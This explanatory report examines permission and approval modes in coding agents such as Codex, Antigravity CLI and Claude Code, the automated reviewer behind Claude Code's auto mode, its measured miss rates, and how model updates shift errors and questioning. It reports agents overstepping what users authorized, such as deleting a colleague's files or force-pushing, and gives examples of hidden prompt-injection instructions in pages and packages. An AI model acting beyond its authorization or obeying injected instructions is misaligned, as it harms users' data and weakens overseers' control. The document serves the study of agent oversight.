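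Crosley had not tested what happens when a user resumes a thread whose saved policy is `untrusted`. The case is narrow, but it affects people who had chosen the cautious setting. They can check which policy applies by typing `/status` after resuming the thread.

A leftover sandbox setting can also take effect without an error. Codex has introduced permission profiles, a newer way to define what the agent can reach, but according to OpenAI's documentation they don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings and ignores the default profile, unless an administrator has set a managed list of profiles. A user could write a strict new profile that has no effect because of one forgotten line. People who followed the common advice for replacing `untrusted`, which is to change the approval policy and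 leave the sandbox mode alone, still have that line in their files.

### What "Ask for approval" means

Users who have lost `untrusted` will find an option in the permissions menu that sounds like it, called "Ask for approval". OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, defines this option as a writable workspace with `on-request`. Codex can edit files in the workspace and run routine local commands without asking, but it asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace.

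OpenAI's earlier manual labeled a sample configuration with `untrusted` and a read-only sandbox "Always ask for approval mode". A user who learned the phrase there could pick the similarly named "Ask for approval" and reasonably believe that she had restored her old setup. The `/status` command would seem to confirm this, since Crosley found that it displays `on-request`, a different setting, as "Ask for approval". Nothing on the screen would show her the mistake until she noticed a change she hadn't approved.

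The label is accurate in a limited sense, because Codex does ask for approval of some actions, but it doesn't specify which ones. "Ask before leaving the workspace" would be slightly longer but would include the information users need.

An early version of Codex had a similar problem. The documentation for its Suggest mode said every shell command required approval, but the program ran commands it classified as safe without approval. The developers changed the program to match the documentation. "Ask for approval" already works as documented, so the misunderstanding depends on what the user expects.

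Some users of the editor extension also complained that they could not find the approval selector. OpenAI places it under the chat input and describes three choices: default permissions, full access and a custom configuration taken from `config.toml`. If the selector is set to either of the first two, a user's edits to that file may not apply to the session. In the newer desktop app, "Ask for approval" is always in the menu, but the modes for automated review and full access appear only after the user enables them in the settings. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats. Having to enable full access before selecting it makes it harder to choose by accident.

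### "Request review" in Antigravity CLI

Users who moved from Gemini CLI to Google's Antigravity CLI had a similar problem with the word "review". Gemini CLI's approval modes mostly determine which actions run without a prompt. The default mode asks before file edits and shell commands, `auto_edit` allows edits without asking, and `yolo` approves everything. A planning mode allows reading but no changes.

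Antigravity adds a kind of review that these modes don't have. Its agents produce artifacts, documents such as a task list or an implementation plan, for the user to read and comment on. The desktop editor that Google released in November 2025 offered "Request Review" as an option in separate settings for artifacts and terminal commands. Neither setting made the agent stop before each file edit, so a user could approve the plan and then read the changes after the agent had made them.

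One user who had migrated to Antigravity CLI set `request-review` and reported that the agent's file edits were not submitted for review. If the CLI uses the phrase as the desktop editor did, the setting worked as designed. It could also have been a bug, or another setting may have taken precedence, and one report isn't enough to tell which. The user's expectation was reasonable because edits were one of the main things users reviewed in Gemini CLI's default mode, so a setting with "review" in its name seemed to offer the same protection.

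Reviewing a plan can be more useful than approving edits one at a time, especially for a user who has stopped reading the edits. But the review happens before the agent has written anything, and a sensible plan to "update the login code" may still lead to a change that removes a security check. A user who no longer gets a prompt before each edit therefore needs to read the finished changes. They also need to check the sandbox settings separately, because a review setting does not limit what a command can access once it runs. Gemini CLI's sandbox was off by default, so people who never configured one were relying on prompts alone.

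Another user had the opposite complaint, that Antigravity CLI kept prompting for approval of remote commands. This is also one person's account. The tool may have saved each approval only for the exact command, so every new instruction to the remote machine required another. Asking each time is defensible for a server that other people depend on, but it can cause approval fatigue.

Users are more likely to notice an extra approval prompt than a missing one, so complaints on a vendor's forum will tend to overrepresent prompts added by a migration and underrepresent those it removed. Users look for a replacement when a mode disappears from the menu, as they did after Codex's error, but they have no reason to check a mode that behaves differently under a familiar name.

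## Automated review as the default in Claude Code

Anthropic did roughly the reverse with Claude Code. It renamed a familiar mode without changing its behavior, then replaced it as the default with auto mode, which has an automated reviewer.

### From an option to the default

In March 2026, Anthropic released a preview of auto mode aimed at people who would otherwise start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a flag that turns off nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic still advised them to use auto mode in isolated environments. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on 25 March, the engineer John Hughes called the mode a substantial improvement for that group but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully.

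Anthropic added the mode to the Pro plan in May, according to its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, the mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

In early July, Anthropic had renamed the old mode, previously called "default". According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), the terminal and code editors now display it as "Manual", and existing configurations keep working. The stored value is still `default`, but Claude Code also accepts `manual`.

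A settings file containing `"defaultMode": "default"` still selects manual mode, which is no longer the default. The line looks redundant, so a colleague tidying the file could delete it and move everyone who relies on it to auto mode. Writing `manual` instead avoids the confusion. Keeping the old value's meaning was still the right decision, because if `default` had come to mean whatever Anthropic currently ships, people who had stored it to keep their prompts would have lost them in August.

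### Who was switched and how to go back

The switch depended on the user's plan and on what she or her employer had already set:

| Situation | How a new session starts |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team plan, no default set | Auto, with a one-time notice |
| User had set another default | As before, unless she accepts a one-time offer to switch |
| Administrator had set a default | As before |
| Enterprise plan, API or cloud provider, no default set | Manual at first, auto since version 2.1.283 |
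| Organization with the HIPAA configuration (for US health data) | Manual |
| Model that auto mode doesn't support, such as Opus 4.5 | Manual |
| Unattended run with `claude -p`, no mode set | Manual since version 2.1.302, so actions that need approval fail |

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

A user can return to Manual for one session by pressing Shift+Tab once. To make Manual the default, she can set `defaultMode` to `manual` in `~/.claude/settings.json`. Administrators can choose a default for everyone or remove auto mode. An ask rule for `git push` lets a user keep approving most pushes herself while leaving everything else to the automated reviewer.

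Leaving Manual mode again is just as easy, perhaps too easy. Since version 2.1.247, a Manual-mode prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and switches the rest of the session to automated review. A similar option appears when Claude presents a plan. A user who deliberately returned to Manual could undo that choice through inattention, although the status bar shows the active mode.

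From version 2.1.142 onwards, a project's own settings file can't select auto mode. Claude Code reads settings from a `.claude` folder inside the project as well as from the home folder, but it ignores the value `auto` in the project's copy (Hightower, 2026, *Claude Code*). This guards against the same risk that led Kiro to keep project rules out of the repository. The reviewer's custom rules don't load from the project's settings files either.

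The change of default seems to have weakened this protection. According to Anthropic, when a project file sets the mode to `auto`, Claude Code ignores the value and uses the built-in default rather than the `defaultMode` in the user's home folder. That was safe while the built-in default was Manual. Now it is usually auto, so a developer who has chosen Manual in her own settings would apparently still start in auto mode in such a project. She can prevent this by starting Claude Code with `--permission-mode manual`, which overrides every settings file. Anthropic already uses a better fallback when a project file sets the mode to `bypassPermissions`, starting the session in Manual.

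Text in the repository can still reach the reviewer, because the reviewer receives the project's CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic recommends using this file for instructions such as "never force push". Since the reviewer also receives instructions that other people have put there, it is worth taking a minute to read an unfamiliar project's CLAUDE.md before starting work.

### How the reviewer decides

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code handles each one in a fixed order:

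1. It applies the user's permission rules, except the broad allow rules that auto mode suspends. A narrow rule, such as one for `npm test`, still lets the command run unreviewed.
2. It runs most reads, and edits inside the project, without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can inspect those edits through version control. Writes to sensitive places, such as Git's own folder and shell startup files, do go to the reviewer.
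3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, a second pass reasons about the same material before deciding.

The second pass trades some safety for convenience. In the March tests, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 actions from the ordinary work of Anthropic's staff, and the second cut that to 0.4%. But it also cleared some actions it should have stopped, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

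The reviewer receives the user's messages, CLAUDE.md and a record of Claude's actions, apart from read-only lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions. A separate scan looks for such instructions before Claude reads the results. Without the results of commands, the reviewer often can't check facts. For example, if Claude cancels job `abc123`, the only evidence that the job belongs to the user may be in the output of an earlier command.

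The reviewer also has to judge what the user authorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude starts deleting branches on the shared server. The reviewer should block this because the request was vague and the user may have meant only her local copies.

The user can lift many blocks by naming the action. "Force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Nothing she writes lifts a "hard deny", a category that includes sending private data outside. If she writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, so she isn't relying only on the working model to follow the instruction. That protection can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops her message, but a deny rule would stay in force.

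Anthropic can also change what the reviewer allows without changing the mode. In March, the reviewer blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch by default, but it now allows them. This change loosened the rules for anyone already using auto mode, and nothing in their settings or status bar would have shown it.

After a block, Claude is usually told which rule it broke, and its instructions are to find a safer approach rather than work around the check. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of blocked actions. If blocks accumulate, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, and approving the action turns auto mode back on. This prompt deserves more attention than most because it follows repeated refusals and may reach someone who hasn't looked at the session for an hour.

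Nobody can answer such a prompt in an unattended run. Anthropic originally had the process end when it reached the limit. Now the action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The system also refuses the action when the reviewer returns no usable verdict.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's central evidence for the switch is a comparison of people and the reviewer on the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permission prompts.

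Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a command that Anthropic describes as "clearly dangerous". The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

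| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. Adding a typical tester after the reviewer would have improved the result by about half a percentage point. The testers also got worse with repetition, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

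The sample is too large for chance to explain the difference. It is less clear how the 13.6% catch rate applies to individual users, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Every user might catch about one in seven dangerous commands, or about a seventh of users might read every prompt and catch nearly all the dangerous commands while the rest catch almost none. In the second case, the new default protects most users better but takes a good safeguard away from the careful ones. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would distinguish the two cases, although it might make testers suspicious.

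The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's March figure of 0.4% for false alarms suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything in ordinary work, but that test used different actions and an earlier version.

### Error rates when the danger is less obvious

The planted commands were dangerous on their face. Other tests used actions that were wrong because of what the user had or hadn't asked for, and the reviewer did worse on them:

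| Test | Bad actions the reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, simulated data theft, March | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping, March | 17% |
| AmPermBench, all actions, April | 81.0% |
| AmPermBench, only actions the reviewer judged, April | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench tasks, newer version, November | 54% |

The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push.

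*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, introduced a benchmark called AmPermBench. Its 128 tasks involve maintaining software systems, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves the scope or the risk unclear. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized.

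The reviewer never saw 93 of the 253 actions, which was part of the problem. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, Claude often edited a file inside the project that recorded the system's state, and auto mode allows such edits without review. Among the other 160 actions, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the workload and don't see a contradiction.

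In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on a November version of Claude Code. Its reviewer blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its decisions also varied between runs, with 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions approved in the first run and 10 and 16 in two later ones. The comparable reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code approved even more out-of-scope actions, 93% and 80%, although each judged its own agent's actions.

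Across the three tools, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read, which explains most of these errors. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that she meant only her own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, misses by Claude Code's reviewer fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and the share of authorized actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude, the working model, repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, it proposed nothing out of scope, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer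 key, so they were more complete than a busy user's instructions usually are. Still, adding "only my files, only in the test environment" to a cleanup request takes almost no effort.

AmPermBench therefore tests cases where asking the user for permission should help most, because the user knows which files are hers and the reviewer lacks that information. Neither study measured how many of these actions a person would have caught, and someone who approves 97% of prompts may well approve these too. But Anthropic's experiment can't show whether that would happen, because it used commands that anyone paying attention could recognize as dangerous.

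### The break-even calculation

Blocking a larger share of dangerous commands doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because an agent that rarely stops can do more work and attempt more dangerous commands. Let $h$ be the share that a person catches, $a$ the share that the reviewer catches, and $k$ the number of dangerous commands attempted in auto mode for each one attempted in Manual. The same number gets through when

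$$k(1-a) = 1-h, \qquad k = \frac{1-0.136}{1-0.89} = \frac{0.864}{0.11} \approx 7.9.$$

Of 1,000 dangerous commands, a person would let through about 864 and the automated reviewer about 110. If auto mode doubled the number of dangerous commands attempted, the reviewer would let through about 220. The reviewer would lose its advantage if unattended work produced roughly eight times as many dangerous commands.

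Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Nine is above the break-even point, but it is the wrong number to use here because the time between stops grows even if Claude does the same work. Anthropic's figure for output is closer to what is needed. Among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same proportion, about 138 would get through, far fewer than 864.

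Some users could still reach an eightfold increase. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he often runs three or four sessions at once, and that one agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Going from one supervised eight-hour session a day to four sixteen-hour sessions multiplies agent time by eight. Whether dangerous commands increase in proportion depends on the work.

The break-even point also depends heavily on who is being replaced:

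| Comparison | Person catches | Reviewer catches | Break-even increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all (`bypassPermissions`) | 0% | 89% | 9.1 times |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 89% | 8.6 times |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 89% | 7.9 times |
| Careful user (assumed) | 50% | 89% | 4.5 times |
| Very careful user (assumed) | 80% | 89% | 1.8 times |
| Average tester, reviewer's March rate | 13.6% | 83% | 5.1 times |
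| Average tester, reviewer's November rate | 13.6% | 46% | 1.6 times |

The last two rows are rough because they combine a human rate from one kind of action with a reviewer's rate from another, but they show that the margin could be thin for vague maintenance requests. The calculation also treats every dangerous command as equally harmful, but one that runs at 3 a.m. may do damage for hours before anyone sees it.

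### The case for the switch and the objections

The best argument for the new default is that many users had already stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. For these people, auto mode adds a check where there was almost none. Anthropic says auto mode stopped accidents at the company, including one in which Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after failing to upload it to an internal drive.

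Anthropic has an interest in the result because it commissioned the experiment and sells models that are more useful when they can run for hours. Outsiders did some of the testing, though Anthropic hired them too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. When Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also published its own unflattering figure of 17%. However, no independent group has repeated the comparison with people.

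In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of its 720 attempts on each of three models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with every check turned off. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks without help, which is good for users but means the test provides little evidence of how much protection the reviewer adds.

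The testers were also paid to finish an exercise and had nothing at stake, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer guarding her company's database. That is a fair objection, but even if real users were four times as attentive, they would catch about 54% of such commands, still well below 89%.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment only moderately, because users chose their own mode, and if the safety systems flag trivial problems more readily in auto mode, its percentage will be misleadingly low.

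Another worry is that all auto mode users now share one reviewer, so an attacker who finds a command it misjudges can use that command against all of them. Careless people would make different mistakes from one another. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who broadly accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting, gives an example on his blog. A software package could tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running its tests, and the helper could steal data. The command looks like routine setup, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it.

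People would probably approve that command too. In the experiment, 86% of them made the same mistake about commands that were much easier to recognize. A weakness in a shared reviewer is also quicker to fix than users' inattention, since one update can fix it for everyone. But that fix comes too late for the people already affected. A sandbox that can't reach the network or their private files protects them better than either kind of approval.

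The loss of awareness is harder to answer. Approving edits one by one was tedious, but it kept some users roughly informed about what the agent was doing. They can still follow code edits by reading the finished changes, but not actions that leave no changes to read, such as restarting a server. Hightower points out that if a company's stated control is that the developer approves each action, the new default makes that statement false.

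Some of Anthropic's customers still have people approve the actions that matter most. The Nuro engineer goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. All three had to recognize that the default was wrong for part of their work before they could override it.

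## Replacing the model behind an unchanged interface

A developer can keep her approval mode, permission rules and sandbox through an update and still lose a check, because some of an agent's questions come from the model rather than from any setting. Suppose she asks the agent to delete old log files. The old model asked whether she meant the ones from before June, but the new model picks a cutoff date and deletes them. Her rules allowed both models to delete the files without approval, so the update hasn't widened the agent's permissions, but she no longer gets to choose the date.

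A new model can also do the same work differently. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models on 110 coding tasks in one harness. GPT-5.4 used about 24 tool operations per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol used about 13. GPT-5.6 Sol also made 72% of its recognized file edits through short Python scripts. A user who approves every step would get roughly half as many requests, but for many file changes she would have to work out what a script does. Rules she wrote for the file-editing tool may also not apply to these scripts.

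The hardest change to notice is in where the model makes mistakes. Users learn which tasks they can leave to the old model and which they have to check. If the new model fails at different tasks, they end up checking the wrong ones.

### The compatibility score

The idea of measuring this comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Their example is a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the 95% accurate software with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may act on the wrong predictions.

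In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues extended the term to people. An update is compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right on every case where she trusted the old version and it was right. Developers can rarely track what each user believes, so the researchers also defined a score that needs only the two versions' answers:

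$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update adds no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version fails on everything the old one got right.

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88, but the new one is right on only 70 of the old 80:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
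|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by eight points, and compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875. Suppose the user has learned exactly where the old model fails and checks only those 20 cases. Before the update, she caught every error. Afterwards, she catches the two errors that remain in those cases but misses ten new ones in cases she doesn't check, even though the model's total errors have fallen from 20 to 12.

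A score of 0.875 is about what chance would produce. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would be right on 88% of the 80 cases the old one got right, or about 70. In this example, a user who knows where the old model failed can infer almost nothing about where the new one will.

Ordinary training doesn't discourage new errors in particular, because it takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a term that does:

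$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

Here $L$ is the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. $D$, which the researchers call dissonance, is the same penalty counted only on examples the old model got right. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda_c$. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, a mistake on one of those examples is penalized twice as much as the same mistake elsewhere. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

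They used three datasets to predict whether a convicted person would reoffend, a borrower would fail to repay, or a patient would die in hospital. For each, they trained an old classifier on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, at first without the extra term. The performance figures below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction | Logistic regression, old → new | Compatibility | Neural network, old → new | Compatibility |
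|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Failure to repay | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new classifier performed better overall, yet each failed on at least 24% of the cases its predecessor had got right. A classifier trained on only 200 examples gets some cases right by luck, so these figures may overstate the problem for a mature product. Adding the dissonance term let the researchers raise compatibility partway with little loss of performance, but getting close to full compatibility reduced performance more.

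In the user study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in which an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not. For each object, the player either accepted Marvin's label or had the correct answer computed. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted every label also earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

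Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update added no new errors, players did better than they would have without it. When it moved the errors elsewhere, players did worse than they would have without it, because they had to relearn where Marvin made mistakes.

The payoffs help explain this. A player who knew exactly when the original Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object. If the updated Marvin's errors all fell on objects where she trusted its labels, and she kept playing the same way, she would accept right labels on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%. Her earnings would fall to 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin had improved.

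Players could recover because the game showed them the result of every choice, which people who use an agent often don't see.

### Regressions between language model versions

Researchers studying this problem in language tasks call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports negative flips across text classification tasks, even after very slight changes in training. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% for some updates of larger language models, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. It proposes a compatibility adapter, an add-on trained to reduce the flips while keeping most of the improvement.

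In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the flip rate across five updates of open models. They define it as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score.

| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
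|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 28.3% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 19 of these 20 comparisons. In the most extreme one, Mistral's score on the harder maths problems rose by 1.8 points, but the new version failed 248 of the 449 that the old one had solved. Some of the multiple-choice flips probably occurred because the old version had guessed correctly by luck. The models are small, date from 2023 to 2025 and ran without a separate reasoning phase, so current agents may flip less often.

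Whether the flips occur on answers that already looked doubtful also matters for oversight. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence identified them fairly well (0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance). On two sets of programming tasks the figure ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, so many new failures were on tasks where the old model had been confident. A model's confidence isn't the same as a user's trust, but a developer who had learned to check only the code that looked shaky would probably miss some of these failures.

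Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in a third. A vendor would have to keep the old model running to offer this, and the benefit looks uncertain.

### Whether the new model stops to ask

A model can get better at its work and still consult the user less. The compatibility score could cover this if it counted questions instead of answers, measuring how often the new model stops to ask in cases where the old one rightly did. *RADE* (2026) proposes a related measure, which counts how often two versions choose a different kind of outcome for the same request, such as answering, abstaining, escalating or authorizing an action. This rate doesn't distinguish improvements from losses, so someone still has to inspect the requests that changed.

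Most of the direct evidence on whether assistants ask before acting compares different models, not a model and its successor. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which an assistant could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair, the user asks the assistant to clean up generated files, and the assistant can either move a thumbnail to the Trash or delete it permanently. Three computer science students judged what the assistant should do.

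GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, compared with 41.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. A user who has seen one model pause before permanent deletions therefore can't assume that its replacement will.

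All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the task than when they judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two setups differed in several ways, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference caused the drop. Still, a company that checks a new model by asking it what it would do could greatly overestimate how cautious the model is.

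Written rules were much more reliable. When a policy stated when to ask, the three models Pochampally tested followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A user who writes "ask before deleting anything permanently" is therefore more likely to keep that behavior through an update than one who depends on the old model's default behavior, and an ask rule in the harness is more reliable still.

Newer models don't reliably ask fewer clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviors that support human control, including asking such questions, and found that more capable models didn't consistently show more of these behaviors.

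According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Opus 4.7 interprets instructions more literally than Opus 4.6 and doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another. That should reduce unrequested work, but it could also weaken a safety instruction. If a project file includes an instruction to ask before changing the billing folder, Opus 4.6 might also ask before changing payment code stored elsewhere, but Opus 4.7 is less likely to.

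Opus 5 can err the other way. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps nobody requested and that it hands work to sub-agents more readily than earlier models. Anthropic suggests an instruction to keep the model within the scope of the request, which also tells it to make routine judgment calls itself and check in only when different readings "would lead to materially different work". A developer who adds this instruction to stop the extra steps will probably get fewer questions as well.

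Users can also lose sight of the model's reasoning. Opus 4.6 returned a summary of its reasoning by default, but from Opus 4.7 onwards the reasoning is blank unless the developer requests the summary. Anthropic calls this a silent change. In a product that displayed the summary, users who used to interrupt the model when its reasoning went wrong would see only a long pause.

Vendors' overall safety comparisons may not reveal changes like these. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that it performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations of its usage policy, user wellbeing and child safety, but two models with equal averages can fail on different cases. In a preliminary run described in Kaplan (2026), *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, two small open models trained on harmful advice shifted on self-interest and on accepting human oversight, but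 the overall score across seven kinds of behavior didn't change.

In Kaplan's main experiment, when one of the models reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. These were deliberate changes to small models, not vendor updates, but they show that the reasoning setting can affect test results. Requests that don't specify this setting run without reasoning on Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5, so a developer who changes only the model name in such a request also turns reasoning on.

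### Fixed names, moving names and retirement

Developers who use a model through a vendor's programming interface (API) choose it by name. Some names are fixed, or "pinned", to one version. These often include a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, which Anthropic used in an earlier migration checklist. Other names are aliases, which the vendor can point at a newer version. Anthropic describes `claude-opus-5` as a fixed name even though it has no date, so developers can't tell the two kinds apart by format alone.

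If an agent calls its model through an alias, its behavior can change without any action by the developer. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of GPT-5 through the API, from August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones in long conversations, and in October the ratio was reversed. Kaplan points out that the vendor can update the model behind the name "GPT-5". The team that created the test ran it in August and a different team ran it in October, so differences in how they ran it could explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which makes a real change in GPT-5 more likely.

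A fixed model name is safer but may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the experiment could also produce zeros in every run, and this is a single case. It is still a reason to repeat important tests occasionally, even on a pinned model.

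The model can also change partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model as a safeguard against misuse. Users can manage the automatic switching. A user doing legitimate security work could also find that a different model has taken over a task she was supervising.

People who use a vendor's app have less control than API developers. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, Enterprise and Edu workspaces now use the newest models automatically, and those that depend on an older model can turn on access to it for a limited transition period. Even pinning a version only postpones the change, because vendors eventually retire old versions.

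Anthropic and OpenAI both publish advice on adjusting to a new model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists differences that include "approvals" for Fable 5.2 and "initiative and scope" for Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to define when the model should ask questions, when it should make assumptions and how proactive it should be. This advice is useful to people who write a product's instructions, but the product's users may never see it.

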